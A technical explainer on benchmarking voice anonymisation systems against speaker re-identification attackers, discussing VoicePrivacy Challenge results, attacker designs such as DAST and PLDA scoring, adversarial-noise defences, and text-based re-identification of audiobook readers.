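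A semi-informed EER is a worst-case figure that describes what happens if a capable person tries to identify a speaker. It doesn't measure how likely such an attempt is, and most people who might want to identify a voice won't do what the semi-informed attacker does. They would need clean recordings of the right person, a copy of the system, the skill to train a recogniser and a reason to bother. A curious colleague with off-the-shelf software is closer to the ignorant attacker. A hospital that withholds useful data solely because of a semi-informed EER may therefore give up benefits to prevent an attack that nobody would attempt.

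An attacker can also have advantages other than knowing the anonymisation method. For example, an attacker who knows nothing about voice conversion may still know that the target lives alone in a particular neighbourhood. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026) specifies attackers by their objective, opportunity and resources, and gives both an ignorant and a semi-informed attacker the speakers' census areas and household sizes.

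Much of this argument doesn't apply to a release like Bridge2AI-Voice. The adult dataset contains features computed from unconverted speech, so an attacker has no pseudo-speaker to guess. Anyone who follows the documented settings can compute matching features from a podcast and train a recogniser on them, so informed attackers are the normal case.

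## Running the standard benchmark for voice anonymisation

The VoicePrivacy Challenge provides a fixed set of recordings, scripts and pretrained models for running the semi-informed attack, so that teams with different anonymisation systems can compare their results. The materials are public, and a tester can use them without entering the competition. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same recogniser, list of pairs and software version, all of which changed during 2026.

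### The procedure

The test set for English uses four collections of speech. IEMOCAP consists of acted conversations with emotion labels.

| Speech | Speakers | Utterances | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, training | 921 | 104,014 | Adapting the recogniser |
| LibriSpeech, enrolment | 29 | 438 | The attacker's known recordings |
| LibriSpeech, trial | 40 | 1,496 | Recordings to link, and to transcribe |
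| IEMOCAP | 10 | 5,531 | Recognising emotions |

Miao and colleagues set out the 2026 procedure, which keeps most of the steps from 2024:

1. Anonymise all four collections, one utterance at a time and without using speaker labels. The output must be audio, so a system that produces only transcripts or features can't enter.
2. Fine-tune the recogniser on the anonymised training speech, using the original speakers as labels. In 2024, teams trained an ECAPA-TDNN from scratch at this step.
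3. Compute an embedding for each enrolment utterance, and average the embeddings for each speaker.
4. Compute the cosine similarity for every pair on the official list, then find the EER.
5. Transcribe the anonymised trial utterances with a speech recogniser trained on unaltered speech, and compute the word error rate (WER).
6. Run an emotion recogniser, also trained on unaltered speech, on the anonymised IEMOCAP recordings.

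Averaging the enrolment embeddings helps the attacker. Each speaker has about 15 enrolment utterances, and the system may have given each one a different pseudo-speaker. If these differences are random and independent, averaging n embeddings divides their standard deviation by √n, so 15 utterances reduce it to about a quarter. Averaging doesn't weaken any trace of the original speaker that all 15 share. The benchmark scores each trial utterance separately, so it doesn't measure what an attacker could do with several trials known to come from one person.

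The emotion score is the unweighted average recall (UAR). Recall for an emotion is the share of utterances with that emotion that the recogniser labels correctly, and the UAR is the mean over four emotions:

UAR = (R_neutral + R_sad + R_angry + R_happy) / 4

Guessing gives 25%, and unaltered speech gives about 71%. A low WER and a high UAR mean that the speech is still useful.

The teams anonymise the attacker's training speech themselves, so a mistake in that step can make their system look safer. According to Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), one of the leading entries in 2024 didn't use the same randomisation for its training speech as for its test speech. Its EER of 40.4% may therefore partly reflect a badly trained attacker.

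### A list with 29 enrolled speakers

The 2026 evaluation plan pairs 29 enrolled speakers, 16 women and 13 men, with trial utterances from 40 speakers. Its list has 997 same-speaker pairs and 40,807 different-speaker pairs, 20,154 of them between a woman and a man. The list omits 1,580 of the 42,387 different-speaker pairs that would come from matching every enrolled speaker with every trial utterance. The organisers later updated the list.

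The list has more than 40,000 pairs, but the same-speaker pairs come from only 29 people, with about 34 pairs each. All the pairs for one person share the same averaged enrolment embedding, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If one person went from always being recognised to never being recognised, the false rejection rate at a given threshold would rise by about 3.4 percentage points. In 2024, the organisers computed separate EERs for women and men and averaged them, so one man could change the men's false rejection rate by nearly eight points.

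A 2024 entry from Nankai University shows how much the choice of speakers can matter. The same system had an EER for men of 41.4% on the development set, which teams use for tuning, and 20.3% on the test set. The development set has 14 enrolled men and the test set 13. For women, the figures were 36.1% and 34.1%. From the development results alone, the system would have seemed to protect men better than women.

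The EER on unaltered speech also differed greatly by sex, at 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men. Tomashenko and colleagues conclude that men are inherently easier to verify. The development set shows the same pattern as the test set, but two sets of about 30 enrolled speakers are weak evidence about men and women in general.

### How the attacker changed over four editions

| Edition | Attackers in the official test | Pseudo-speaker chosen for each | Minimum EERs for ranking |
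|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ignorant, lazy-informed, semi-informed | Speaker | None |
| 2022 | Semi-informed | Speaker | 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% |
| 2024 | Semi-informed | Utterance | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% |
| 2026 | Semi-informed, pretrained on converted speech | Utterance | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% |

The 2020 edition used several attackers, and the results differed greatly between them. In Champion and colleagues' tests of that year's x-vector baseline, the EER for women was 49.0% with the ignorant attacker and 17.1% with the retrained one. The 2022 edition kept only the semi-informed attacker.

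In 2024 the organisers required systems to treat each utterance independently, and they used ECAPA-TDNN as the recogniser. They also re-ran an x-vector baseline from 2022, adapted to the new rule. Its EER was 6.1%, hardly better than the 4.6% for unaltered speech, although the closely related 2020 baseline had reached 14% to 17%. The newer recogniser may explain some of the difference. The attacker also now trained on speech in which each utterance had a new pseudo-speaker, which probably contributed.

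Newer designs did much better against the 2024 attacker. The best baseline reached 34.3% and the best submission 49.5%, which is close to guessing. For the 2026 attacker, the organisers combined ECAPA-TDNN with WavLM and pretrained the combined model on converted speech before fine-tuning it on each system's output. The best baseline then fell to 21.3%, and to 17.1% after a software correction.

### What the target EERs reward

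The 2026 edition kept the four minimum EERs from 2024, each of which defines a category. The organisers rank the systems in a category by WER and, separately, by UAR. A system with an EER of 34% competes in the lowest three categories, and the four points above 30% don't improve its rank. The organisers therefore don't have to decide how many word errors a point of EER is worth. The categories also encourage teams to submit several versions of a system with different balances between privacy and usefulness.

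In 2024, 28 submissions qualified for the 10% category, 21 for 20%, 15 for 30% and 6 for 40%. A system from Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications had the lowest WER in the 10%, 20% and 30% categories, at 2.4%, compared with 1.85% for unaltered speech. The system had an EER of 34.5% and a UAR of 61.0%. The lowest WER in the 40% category was 3.2%.

The minimums suggest more precision than a test with 29 enrolled speakers can provide. One baseline cleared the 30% minimum in 2024 by about a quarter of a percentage point, equivalent to roughly three same-speaker pairs. The minimums also don't represent a constant level of protection, because they stayed the same in 2026 while the attacker became stronger.

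### Trading emotion for privacy

The 2024 system with the EER of 49.5% came from Johns Hopkins University. It transcribes each utterance and has a speech synthesiser read out the text, so almost nothing of the original recording survives except the words. The WER was only 3.75%, but the UAR was 30.6%, and the emotion recogniser identified almost none of the sad utterances.

The team's other method, kNN-VC, replaces each short frame of speech with an average of similar frames from another speaker. It kept much more emotion, with a UAR of 56.7%, but its EER was only 6.9%. The team then mixed the two, choosing a method at random for each utterance. The last column below is the average of the two methods' EERs, weighted by how often the system uses each.

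| Share of utterances read from a transcript | UAR | Measured EER | Weighted average EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 15.5% |
| 32.5% | 48.7% | 33.5% | 20.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 41.3% | 24.0% |
| 100% | 30.6% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

Tomashenko and colleagues' summary gives these percentages as the shares for kNN-VC, but the scores fit only if the percentages are the shares of speech read from a transcript. For instance, 40% of 30.6 plus 60% of 56.7 is 46.3, close to the measured UAR of 47.1%.

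The mixed system ranked highest for emotion among the rule-compliant entries with an EER above 40%, but the measured EER almost certainly overstates its protection. If an attacker can tell which method produced each trial, they can treat the two groups separately. For the kNN-VC trials, they can run all the enrolment speech through kNN-VC and use a recogniser trained on that method, which should give an EER of about 6.9%. For the transcript trials, they do little better than guess. With a separate threshold for each group, the overall EER is the weighted average of the two, which is 24.0% for the version with a measured EER of 41.3%.

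Even with that average, six in ten utterances would have almost no protection, and the speaker couldn't choose which ones. Stronger attackers later reduced this system's EER substantially.

The benchmark measures privacy on audiobook readings and emotion on acted conversations, so it can't show how easily an attacker would recognise someone from emotional speech. A system might hide speakers well when they read calmly and less well when they are angry.

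### The same baselines under two official attackers

The organisers supply baseline systems that anyone can run. Four of them were in both the 2024 and 2026 editions.

B2 uses signal processing alone. It represents the peaks of the spectrum by angles φ between 0 and π, where π is the highest frequency in the recording, and replaces each angle with

φ′ = φ^α

It draws α at random between 0.5 and 0.9 for each utterance. With α = 0.8 and a recording that extends to 8,000 Hz, a formant at 500 Hz moves to about 690 Hz and one at 3,500 Hz moves to about 3,280 Hz. Frequencies near 2,550 Hz, where φ = 1, hardly move.

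B3 transcribes speech into phonemes and resynthesises it with an artificial speaker embedding. It keeps the original durations and multiplies the pitch and energy of each phoneme by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4. B4 turns the content into discrete tokens, and a language model then generates audio tokens in another voice. B5 is a version of the 48-prototype wav2vec 2.0 system from *Anonymizing Speech*.

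*Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* gives EERs for B4 and B5 under both official attackers. B4's EER fell from 30.26% with the 2024 attacker to 14.33% with the 2026 one, and B5's fell from 34.34% to 21.28%. For B4, this means the attacker misses about 140 of the 997 same-speaker pairs at the EER threshold, down from about 300. The anonymisation systems hadn't changed, so the lower EERs reflect a better attack and a different set of pairs.

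The new pairs could change the EER a lot, because about half of the different-speaker pairs in the 2026 list match a woman with a man. If a system leaves some trace of the speaker's sex, these pairs are easy to reject and the EER falls even with the same recogniser; otherwise, they should be as hard as any other pair. The 2026 test also applies one threshold to everyone, whereas the 2024 test used a separate one for each sex. A single threshold can raise the EER if one sex's scores tend to be higher. To separate these effects from the change of recogniser, a tester can score the 2026 recogniser on the same-sex pairs alone, computing the EER for each sex as in 2024.

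Kim and colleagues tested their own live system, LiveAnon, under both protocols and found a similar drop. Its semi-informed EER fell from 32.28% under the 2024 protocol to 17.99% under the 2026 one, and its lazy-informed EER fell further, from 48.75% to 26.08%. The 2026 attacker therefore did better without retraining on LiveAnon's output than the 2024 attacker did with retraining. This is most likely because pretraining on speech from many voice converters trains a recogniser to use cues that also survive in systems it was not trained on, though the new pairs may have contributed too.

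A stronger attacker can also change which system looks best. B4 had a higher EER than B3 in 2024 but a lower one in 2026. An old ranking is therefore a poor guide to which system to use, even if the reader expects all the EERs to be somewhat lower now.

### Three 2026 scores for one baseline

The 2026 scores changed after teams had submitted their systems, because the organisers fixed a bug in how the software normalised speaker embeddings and updated the list of pairs for the English track. *Listen to the Features* (Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that these changes lowered the EERs by about 2.5 points on average and that the final rankings use the corrected figures. Kim and colleagues ran the baselines separately.

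| System | 2024 attacker | 2026, original plan | 2026, Kim and colleagues | 2026, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 4.59% | 3.91% | 4.75% | 3.41% |
| B2 | 4.52% | 4.71% | 3.98% | 3.72% |
| B3 | 27.32% | 16.85% | 15.28% | 14.24% |
| B4 | 30.26% | 14.33% | 13.21% | 11.13% |
| B5 | 34.34% | 21.28% | 18.55% | 17.05% |

For B5, Kim and colleagues' 18.55% lies between the organisers' original 21.28% and their corrected 17.05%. The same is true of the other three baselines. A partly updated version of the software could explain some of this, but probably not all of it, because on unaltered speech Kim and colleagues' figure is higher than both of the organisers' figures. Fine-tuning a network and anonymising the speech again both involve random choices, so results would vary somewhat even with identical software. Repeating the whole procedure several times would show the size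 of this variation.

The effect of the correction is clearest for B4, whose WER and UAR stayed at 5.90% and 42.78%. The organisers therefore probably scored the same B4 recordings both times, yet its EER fell by 3.2 points. By contrast, B2's WER changed from 9.96% to 9.11%, which suggests that the organisers had anonymised the speech again.

The baselines rank in the same order in all three sets of 2026 results, so the disagreement matters less for comparing these systems than for deciding whether one meets a target. B5 was the only baseline with an EER above 20% in the original plan, and no baseline exceeded 20% after the correction. Anyone who reports a 2026 EER should therefore state the software version and the list of pairs.

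The *Preemptive defense* figures for 2026 match the organisers' original ones to the second decimal place for both baselines. They most likely come from the plan or from the same anonymised speech, so they shouldn't count as an independent replication.

### A submission that slipped below the minimum

Schneider and colleagues entered the English track of the 2026 challenge. Their system passes speech through a frozen wav2vec 2.0 model, replaces the resulting features with entries from a dictionary of 65,536, and generates a new sound from those entries, without using a speaker embedding or a pseudo-speaker. Training rewards the system only if wav2vec 2.0 gives similar features for the new sound and the original.

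The resulting speech had a WER of 2.60%, much better than any of the baselines, and an EER of 11.43%, high enough for the 10% category. With the corrected software, the EER fell to 8.92%, below the lowest minimum.

The low WER also calls for some caution because the challenge measures it with a recogniser that is itself built on wav2vec 2.0. The system may therefore be preserving exactly what this family of models uses. Schneider and colleagues point this out and call for tests with other kinds of recogniser. The output also sounds robotic to human listeners. Its average score from three automatic estimators of speech quality, which predict ratings from 1 to 5, was 1.63, compared with 4.11 for the originals. This may be acceptable if only software will process the recordings, but not if researchers need to listen to them.

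The team also tried adding an adversarial speaker classifier during training, similar to the speaker-adversarial branch that Srivastava and colleagues tested in 2019. With a dictionary of 2,048 entries, this raised the EER from 12.03% to 19.48%, but the WER rose from 11.37% to 105.49%, meaning that essentially all the words were lost. For three other versions, the official software failed while training the attacker and produced no semi-informed EER. A tester should treat that as a missing result, even if the lazy-informed EER is high.

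### Four languages and a misleading average

The 2026 edition added a track in which one system must handle French, Spanish, English and German. The organisers fine-tune a separate copy of the recogniser for each language and average the four EERs with equal weight. Emotion scores come from another set of recordings in the same languages.

The track has three baselines. BM1 resembles the old x-vector baseline but takes the content from HuBERT, a self-supervised model, instead of an English speech recogniser. BM2 is a multilingual system related to B3 that transcribes the speech and resynthesises it using the original pitch, energy and durations. In BM3, the synthesiser predicts these from the transcript instead. Each cell gives the EER followed by the WER, and the last row gives the unweighted means of the four languages. Some of the averages printed in the plan differ from these.

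| Language | Unaltered | BM1 | BM2 | BM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 7.51% / 5.67% | 2.49% / 10.07% | 16.64% / 44.22% | 46.53% / 22.47% |
| Spanish | 4.86% / 4.14% | 1.74% / 7.18% | 10.02% / 34.12% | 45.66% / 16.34% |
| English | 4.75% / 6.28% | 3.67% / 9.34% | 8.46% / 17.11% | 22.69% / 13.61% |
| German | 11.39% / 5.88% | 1.57% / 11.62% | 12.10% / 32.38% | 47.26% / 31.34% |
| Mean | 7.13% / 5.49% | 2.37% / 9.55% | 11.81% / 31.96% | 40.54% / 20.94% |

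BM1 made speakers easier for this attacker to recognise in all four languages. One likely reason is that it may choose pseudo-speakers by the old baseline's rule, which gives similar new voices to recordings of the same person. The recogniser may also have been better adapted to BM1's output than to the unaltered speech. BM1 also nearly doubled the WER and cut the UAR from 78.9% to 32.4%.

BM3 reaches the 40% target, but about one word in five is wrong, and its UAR of 24.8% is no better than guessing. It still has a much higher EER and a lower WER than BM2. The main difference is that BM2 keeps the original pitch, energy and timing, so the attacker probably relied mostly on these features to recognise speakers in BM2's output. BM2 gained little from keeping them, since its UAR is only 29.0%.

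The average hides BM3's much weaker protection for English speakers, whose EER was 22.69%, compared with more than 45% for speakers of the other languages. The recogniser may be better at English because its pretraining on converted speech used English recordings. But it isn't generally weak in the other languages, since it recognised BM1's French, Spanish and German speakers even more accurately than its English ones. The test sets are also small, with 18 to 42 speakers per language, and results can vary between sets of this size. For unaltered German speech, the EER was 3.00% on the development set and 11.39% on the test set, with 30 speakers in each. A system can meet the 40% target on average while falling far below it for one language, so the English figure is a better guide than the average when choosing a system for English recordings.

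## Checking whether a stronger attacker would succeed

An equal error rate (EER) of 40% may mean that the anonymisation removed most of what identifies the speaker, or that the recogniser is bad at finding what remains. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* defines a system's protection as the lowest error rate among all attackers, so the EER from any one attacker is only an upper limit on that protection.

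Privacy overestimation means mistaking a weak recogniser for strong anonymisation. Panariello and colleagues point out that researchers have little incentive to prevent it. A team testing its own anonymisation system gets a better score if the recogniser works badly.

The official 2024 attacker's recogniser seemed weak even on ordinary speech, with an EER of 4.6% on the unaltered LibriSpeech test recordings. In *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2025) got 0.3% on the same recordings with the same type of network, an ECAPA-TDNN. They had noticed that the official recipe didn't train the network properly, so they trained it on VoxCeleb instead of LibriSpeech, with a lower learning rate and twice as many passes through the data.

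### A check for mismatched training

Panariello and colleagues first measured how much mismatched training data weakens an attacker. A recogniser trained on B3's output had an EER of 27.05% on new speakers anonymised by B3, but 44.23% on B4's output and 44.40% on B5's. Nobody would deliberately choose an attacker this badly matched, but milder mismatches occur in published evaluations, as with the system whose EER fell from 40.80% to 10.38% under a better-trained attacker.

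To detect a mismatch, they set aside a tenth of the attacker's training speech and measure a second EER on it. These recordings are new to the recogniser but come from speakers it trained on, so this EER is always lower than the EER for the test speakers. If the gap is unusually large, the recogniser has probably learned something that doesn't carry over to the test speech.

The recogniser trained on B3's output had an EER of about 11% on its own training speakers, 60% below its EER on B3's test speech and 76% below its EER on B4's. Panariello and colleagues plotted the training and test EERs against each other for several properly matched evaluations, fitted a line, and treated points below it as suspicious. They conclude that the method catches every overestimate in the paper, although they say only "nearly all" of the mismatched points fell below the line.

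The check can't show that a recogniser is strong. The line depends on the matched evaluations being sound, but a later attacker cut the EER for one of them, B5, from 34.34% to 19.22%. A weak network can pass by doing equally badly on familiar and unfamiliar speakers. If both EERs are close to 50%, the check doesn't show whether the anonymised speech has no usable traces of the speaker or the training failed.

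### Seven systems under attack

The more direct check is to have people build stronger attackers. The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge, held in late 2024, invited teams to attack seven anonymisation systems from that year's VoicePrivacy Challenge. Three were the baselines B3, B4 and B5. The other four came from participants and had EERs above 40% against the official attacker. The organisers left out systems that only transcribe speech and read it out in a new voice.

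Teams had the speech, a description of each system, and a long list of public models and datasets they could use. Eleven teams made 55 submissions.

The baseline EERs in the table come from *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024). The winning result for T8-5 comes from *Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024), and the other winning results come from a comparison in *DAST* (Arefeen, Miao and colleagues, 2026).

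| System | Method | Baseline attacker | Best entry | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | Phonetic transcript, resynthesised with altered pitch and energy | 27.32% | 20.51% | 25% |
| B4 | Language model over audio tokens | 30.26% | 19.56% | 35% |
| B5 | Quantised wav2vec 2.0 features with the original pitch | 34.34% | 25.51% | 26% |
| T8-5 | Random mix of transcript reading and kNN-VC | 41.28% | 24.85% | 40% |
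| T10-2 | Audio codec that separates words, speaker and emotion | 40.36% | 22.46% | 44% |
| T12-5 | B5 with smoothed pitch | 42.75% | 25.63% | 40% |
| T25-1 | B5's type of content features with emotion from another speaker | 42.13% | 27.77% | 34% |

Other papers give different baseline figures. Zhang and colleagues list 41.10% for T10-2, averaged over the development and test sets. Bakari and colleagues list 33.2% for T12-5, almost ten points below the official figure, and don't explain the difference.

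One team won on every system except T8-5. It took a ResNet34 recogniser already trained on ordinary speech and adapted it to each system's output with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model.

Zhang and colleagues, who won on T8-5, kept the baseline's ECAPA-TDNN but changed the training data and the scoring. The change in scoring mattered far more. Replacing cosine similarity with a PLDA model trained on anonymised speech cut the EER for T8-5 from 40.76% to 26.96%, averaged over the development and test sets. The same change cut the EER for T12-5 from 43.23% to 29.70% but barely affected B3. The embeddings for T8-5 and T12-5 therefore contained a lot of information about the speaker that cosine similarity didn't use.

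PLDA probably helps so much with T8-5 because the system switches at random between two methods, which makes one person's embeddings vary widely. PLDA can learn to discount that variation. The winning EER of 24.85% is close to the 24.0% expected from an attacker who handles the two methods separately.

T12-5 shows how a design can appear to improve privacy when it only makes one recogniser less accurate. With the baseline attacker, smoothing the pitch raised the EER from B5's 34.34% to 42.75%. With the best attacker entry, the two systems' EERs were nearly equal, at 25.51% and 25.63%.

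### Training on many kinds of converted speech

Arefeen and colleagues trained their attacker, DAST, in three stages. The first used ordinary speech from VoxCeleb2. The second used about 9,000 hours of converted speech from eight voice converters, each of which produced 327,600 recordings from 1,172 LibriSpeech speakers. None of these converters was among the seven systems in the challenge. The third stage used the output of the system under attack. The label was always the original speaker, so the network had to learn cues that survive every kind of conversion.

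The network has two streams, one for filterbanks and one for the outputs of a frozen WavLM. Each stream has its own ECAPA-TDNN layers, and the network multiplies the two results before pooling the product over the recording.

The table compares DAST with the challenge winners and with a WavLM recogniser that Bakari and colleagues fine-tuned on each system's output. In the "two stages" column, DAST was not trained on the target system.

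| System | Best challenge entry | Fine-tuned WavLM | DAST, two stages | DAST, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 20.51% | 17.5% | 21.44% | 15.67% |
| B4 | 19.56% | 14.5% | 18.11% | 13.81% |
| B5 | 25.51% | 22.5% | 27.31% | 19.22% |
| T8-5 | 24.85% | 22.8% | 30.49% | 25.92% |
| T10-2 | 22.46% | 32.2% | 8.30% | 7.04% |
| T12-5 | 25.63% | 23.9% | 27.84% | 18.89% |
| T25-1 | 27.77% | 24.1% | 29.91% | 20.81% |

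After two stages, DAST already beat the baseline attacker on all seven systems, even though the baseline had trained on each system's output. An attacker still needs the software to anonymise the enrolment speech, but can do without the 104,014 anonymised training recordings. When the third stage used only a tenth of each speaker's recordings, the EERs were at most about three percentage points higher than when it used all of them.

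On T8-5, Zhang and colleagues' entry and the fine-tuned WavLM both did better than DAST, although Arefeen and colleagues report that DAST beats existing attackers on every system. For every system, at least one attacker now gets an EER below 23%. In 2024, four of the seven had seemed to have EERs above 40%.

The staged training also accounts for less of the improvement than its prominence in the paper suggests. For B5, replacing filterbanks with WavLM features and training only on B5's output cut the EER from 34.34% to 22.92%. Adding the second stream lowered it to 22.78%, and the other two training stages lowered it to 19.22%. The better front end therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain. The converted speech and the test recordings both came from LibriSpeech, so the attacker may do less well on other kinds of speech.

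### Why T10-2 collapsed

The largest drop was for T10-2, from 40.36% to 7.04%. Arefeen and colleagues suggest that some of the eight converters resemble T10-2. Its team also randomised the training and test speech differently, which probably matters more because it misled any attacker who trained on the supplied recordings.

Bakari and colleagues' results support this explanation. One of their recognisers had an EER of 14.4% on T10-2 without training on its output, while the two WavLM recognisers they trained on it had EERs of 32.2% and 29.2%. The first recogniser was designed to use prosody and style, which counts against their suggestion that T10-2 may be particularly good at hiding those cues.

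### Recognising prosody and style

To build that recogniser, Bakari and colleagues converted more than a million VoxCeleb recordings, each to a voice drawn at random from 99 speakers, so that timbre would not reveal the original speaker. The converter keeps the timing of the original, so rhythm, intonation and accent largely survive. The researchers then trained networks to name the original speaker. DAST's second stage uses much the same idea, but with eight converters instead of one.

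On unaltered speech, the prosody and style version of WavLM had an EER of 7.8%, compared with 0.4% for a WavLM trained normally. On B4's output, without retraining, the prosody and style version did better, with an EER of 32.0% compared with 44.5%. A third version, trained on converted LibriSpeech, had an EER of 30.7%, which fell to 28.1% when the attacker left the enrolment speech unaltered.

After Bakari and colleagues fine-tuned the first two versions on B4's output, the two performed almost equally, at 14.8% and 14.5%, so special training helps mainly when the attacker can't retrain. The researchers acknowledge that the converter may also have let some timbre through, so the results don't show exactly which cues the networks used.

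The paper's best-known figure is that earlier tests overestimated the EER of B5, the best 2024 baseline, by 32% relative. The EER fell from about 34% to about 23%, and the 32% is that fall as a share of the higher number. As a share of the lower number, the overestimate is about 50%. The lower EER came from the normally trained WavLM after fine-tuning, so the figure supports using a stronger network but provides little evidence about prosody.

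### Recognising durations alone

Many anonymisation systems leave the length of each speech sound unchanged. Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025), in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, tested whether these lengths are enough to identify a speaker. They represent each sound as a vector with 336 entries, one for each combination of phoneme, position in the word and stress level. The entry that matches the sound holds its length in frames, and the rest are zero. An ECAPA-TDNN turns the sequence of vectors into a speaker embedding.

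They trained the network on original speech from 2,338 LibriSpeech speakers and attacked B3, which keeps the original durations. The table compares the network's test-set EERs with those of an ordinary filterbank recogniser retrained on B3's output.

| Recordings per comparison | Durations, original speech | Durations, B3 | Retrained filterbanks, B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 known, 1 unknown | 24.2% | 30.0% | 22.9% |
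| 4 known, 4 unknown | 5.9% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| 8 known, 8 unknown | 1.8% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 16 known, 1 unknown | 14.0% | 16.6% | 13.1% |

The retrained recogniser was better throughout, but the duration attack came close without using pitch or timbre. Pooling recordings had a larger effect than the choice of attack. B3 seems to give moderate protection when the attacker has one anonymised recording, and almost none when the attacker has eight and knows they come from the same person.

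Tomashenko and colleagues present the attack as universal because the duration network needs no retraining. But the software that located each sound in B3's output was trained on anonymised speech and used exact transcripts. A real attacker would have to get transcripts from a speech recogniser, which makes mistakes.

The vectors also record everything the speaker said, phoneme by phoneme, so the network may have recognised people partly by their words. *VoxATtack* (2025) showed that words can help, improving an ECAPA-TDNN attacker by giving it text as well as sound.

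### Spoiling the attacker's reference recordings

A defender can also try to weaken the attack. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* does this by adding faint noise to a person's ordinary recordings before they go online. If an attacker later anonymises those recordings, the output is largely unintelligible.

The researchers designed the noise for B4 and B5, which both quantise their content features. The aim is to push as many frames as possible to a different dictionary entry. That count changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise, so the method instead looks for the noise δ that maximises

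(1/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − h_t^δ‖₁

where h_t is the feature vector for frame t, h_t^δ is the same vector after adding the noise, and T is the number of frames. The search stops after 700 steps, or once 95% of frames have changed entry. A limit ε controls how strong the noise can be.

The table gives EERs with the 2026 challenge attacker, followed by the word error rate (WER) of the protected recordings before anonymisation. The WER without noise is 1.85%.

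| Noise limit ε | B4: EER / WER | B5: EER / WER |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 14.33% / 1.85% | 21.28% / 1.85% |
| 0.05 | 19.99% / 2.05% | 26.26% / 1.88% |
| 0.1 | 30.59% / 2.39% | 37.30% / 1.97% |
| 0.3 | 44.51% / 7.01% | 47.36% / 2.19% |
| None | 45.14% / 29.58% | 46.64% / 2.59% |

The 29.58% WER is probably too high to reflect the real damage to B4's recordings, because the noise seems to interfere with the particular speech recogniser in the test. Another recogniser had a WER of 6.6%. Quality still suffers at ε = 0.3, where an automatic estimate of how the speech sounds to listeners fell to about 3.5 out of a maximum of 4.5.

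The method works only if the defender controls the recordings that the attacker will find, which rules out a lecture that someone else uploaded or a copy saved before the noise was added. The defender also has to know which anonymisation system to target. The method may suit a person who manages their own social media accounts, but a hospital can't add noise to every recording its patients have posted.

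An attacker who suspects adversarial noise can try to remove it. The researchers tested three ways of doing this on B4. Adding a little random noise, or cleaning the recording with a generative model trained on clean speech, lowered the EER to between 20% and 22%. A similar model trained on speech with adversarial noise removed almost all the protection at ε = 0.3 and below. The researchers argue that the defence still makes an attack more work. This is true, but it gives little protection against an attacker willing to run one more model.

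The attacker may not need to anonymise the reference recordings. Bakari and colleagues obtained their 28.1% for B4 by comparing natural enrolment speech with anonymised trials, which skips the step that the noise targets. The noise might still disturb their recogniser, but until someone tests that, the EER of about 45% applies only to one attack, which the defence was built to stop.

### A checklist for judging the attacker

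1. Look for the recogniser's EER on the same recordings before anonymisation. On LibriSpeech, a well-trained recogniser gets below 1%, so a much higher figure needs an explanation. A low one shows only that the recogniser works on ordinary speech.

2. Check that the attacker anonymised both the enrolment and the training speech, with a new pseudo-speaker for every training recording. The training and test speech should come from the same version of the system with the same kind of randomisation. T10-2 shows what can happen otherwise.

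3. Look for evidence that training succeeded. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar speakers can reveal a mismatch. Running the same attack on a system known to be weak, such as B2, can reveal a failure to learn: if the EER for B2 isn't close to that for unaltered speech, something is wrong with the attacker.

4. Prefer results from several recognisers, including one with a self-supervised front end such as WavLM, and from PLDA as well as cosine similarity. *VoxAnon* uses four attackers because the risk to each speaker varies with the attacker as well as the anonymisation system. The lowest EER is the relevant one, even if it comes from an attack without retraining.

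5. If the designers trained or tuned their system against a recogniser, insist on a held-out one that played no part in the design. Talukder, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Content Leash*, trained a system to fool a small recogniser. By that recogniser's measure, the anonymised voices had nothing in common with the originals, but an independent ECAPA-TDNN still had an EER of 18.35%. Their final system got 26.31% with ECAPA-TDNN, which had guided its training, and 27.86% with a held-out network. The agreement is reassuring, but both tests assume an ignorant attacker, so a retrained one could do much better.

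6. Read the WER next to the EER. One version of Talukder and colleagues' system reached an EER of 41.60% by turning speech into something close to noise, with a WER of 117.58%. With two extra training losses that kept the output close to the original speech, the EER was 21.20% and the WER 8.29%.

7. Find out which features the system leaves unchanged, such as durations or pitch, and whether anyone attacked them directly.

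8. Compare the number of recordings per person in the test with the number in the planned release. A test with one anonymised recording at a time says little about a dataset that groups dozens under one pseudonym.

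## Ruling out clues that do not come from the voice

A low equal error rate (EER) shows that an attacker can match recordings of the same person, but the match need not depend on the voice. Most of the tests so far used LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks read by volunteers. Different speakers usually read different books, so two recordings of one reader often share a subject, a vocabulary and the names of characters. The VoicePrivacy Challenge requires systems to keep the words, so these clues survive even perfect voice anonymisation.

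### Recognising readers by their books

Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Say*, came across the problem when they computed a separate EER for each speaker. Speakers 1673 and 652 in the challenge's development set had EERs below 20% after anonymisation by B3, B4 and B5. These systems work in very different ways, so the attacker was probably using something that all of them leave unchanged. Speaker 1673 had read about the church and its heretics, and speaker 652 about salads and casseroles.

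To find out whether the words alone were enough to identify a speaker, the researchers built an attacker that uses only the correct transcripts. It uses BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, with an added layer that reduces BERT's 768 output values to a 192-value embedding, the same size as ECAPA-TDNN's. They trained the model to classify text by speaker among the 921 LibriSpeech training speakers, then ran the rest of the test the same way as for audio.

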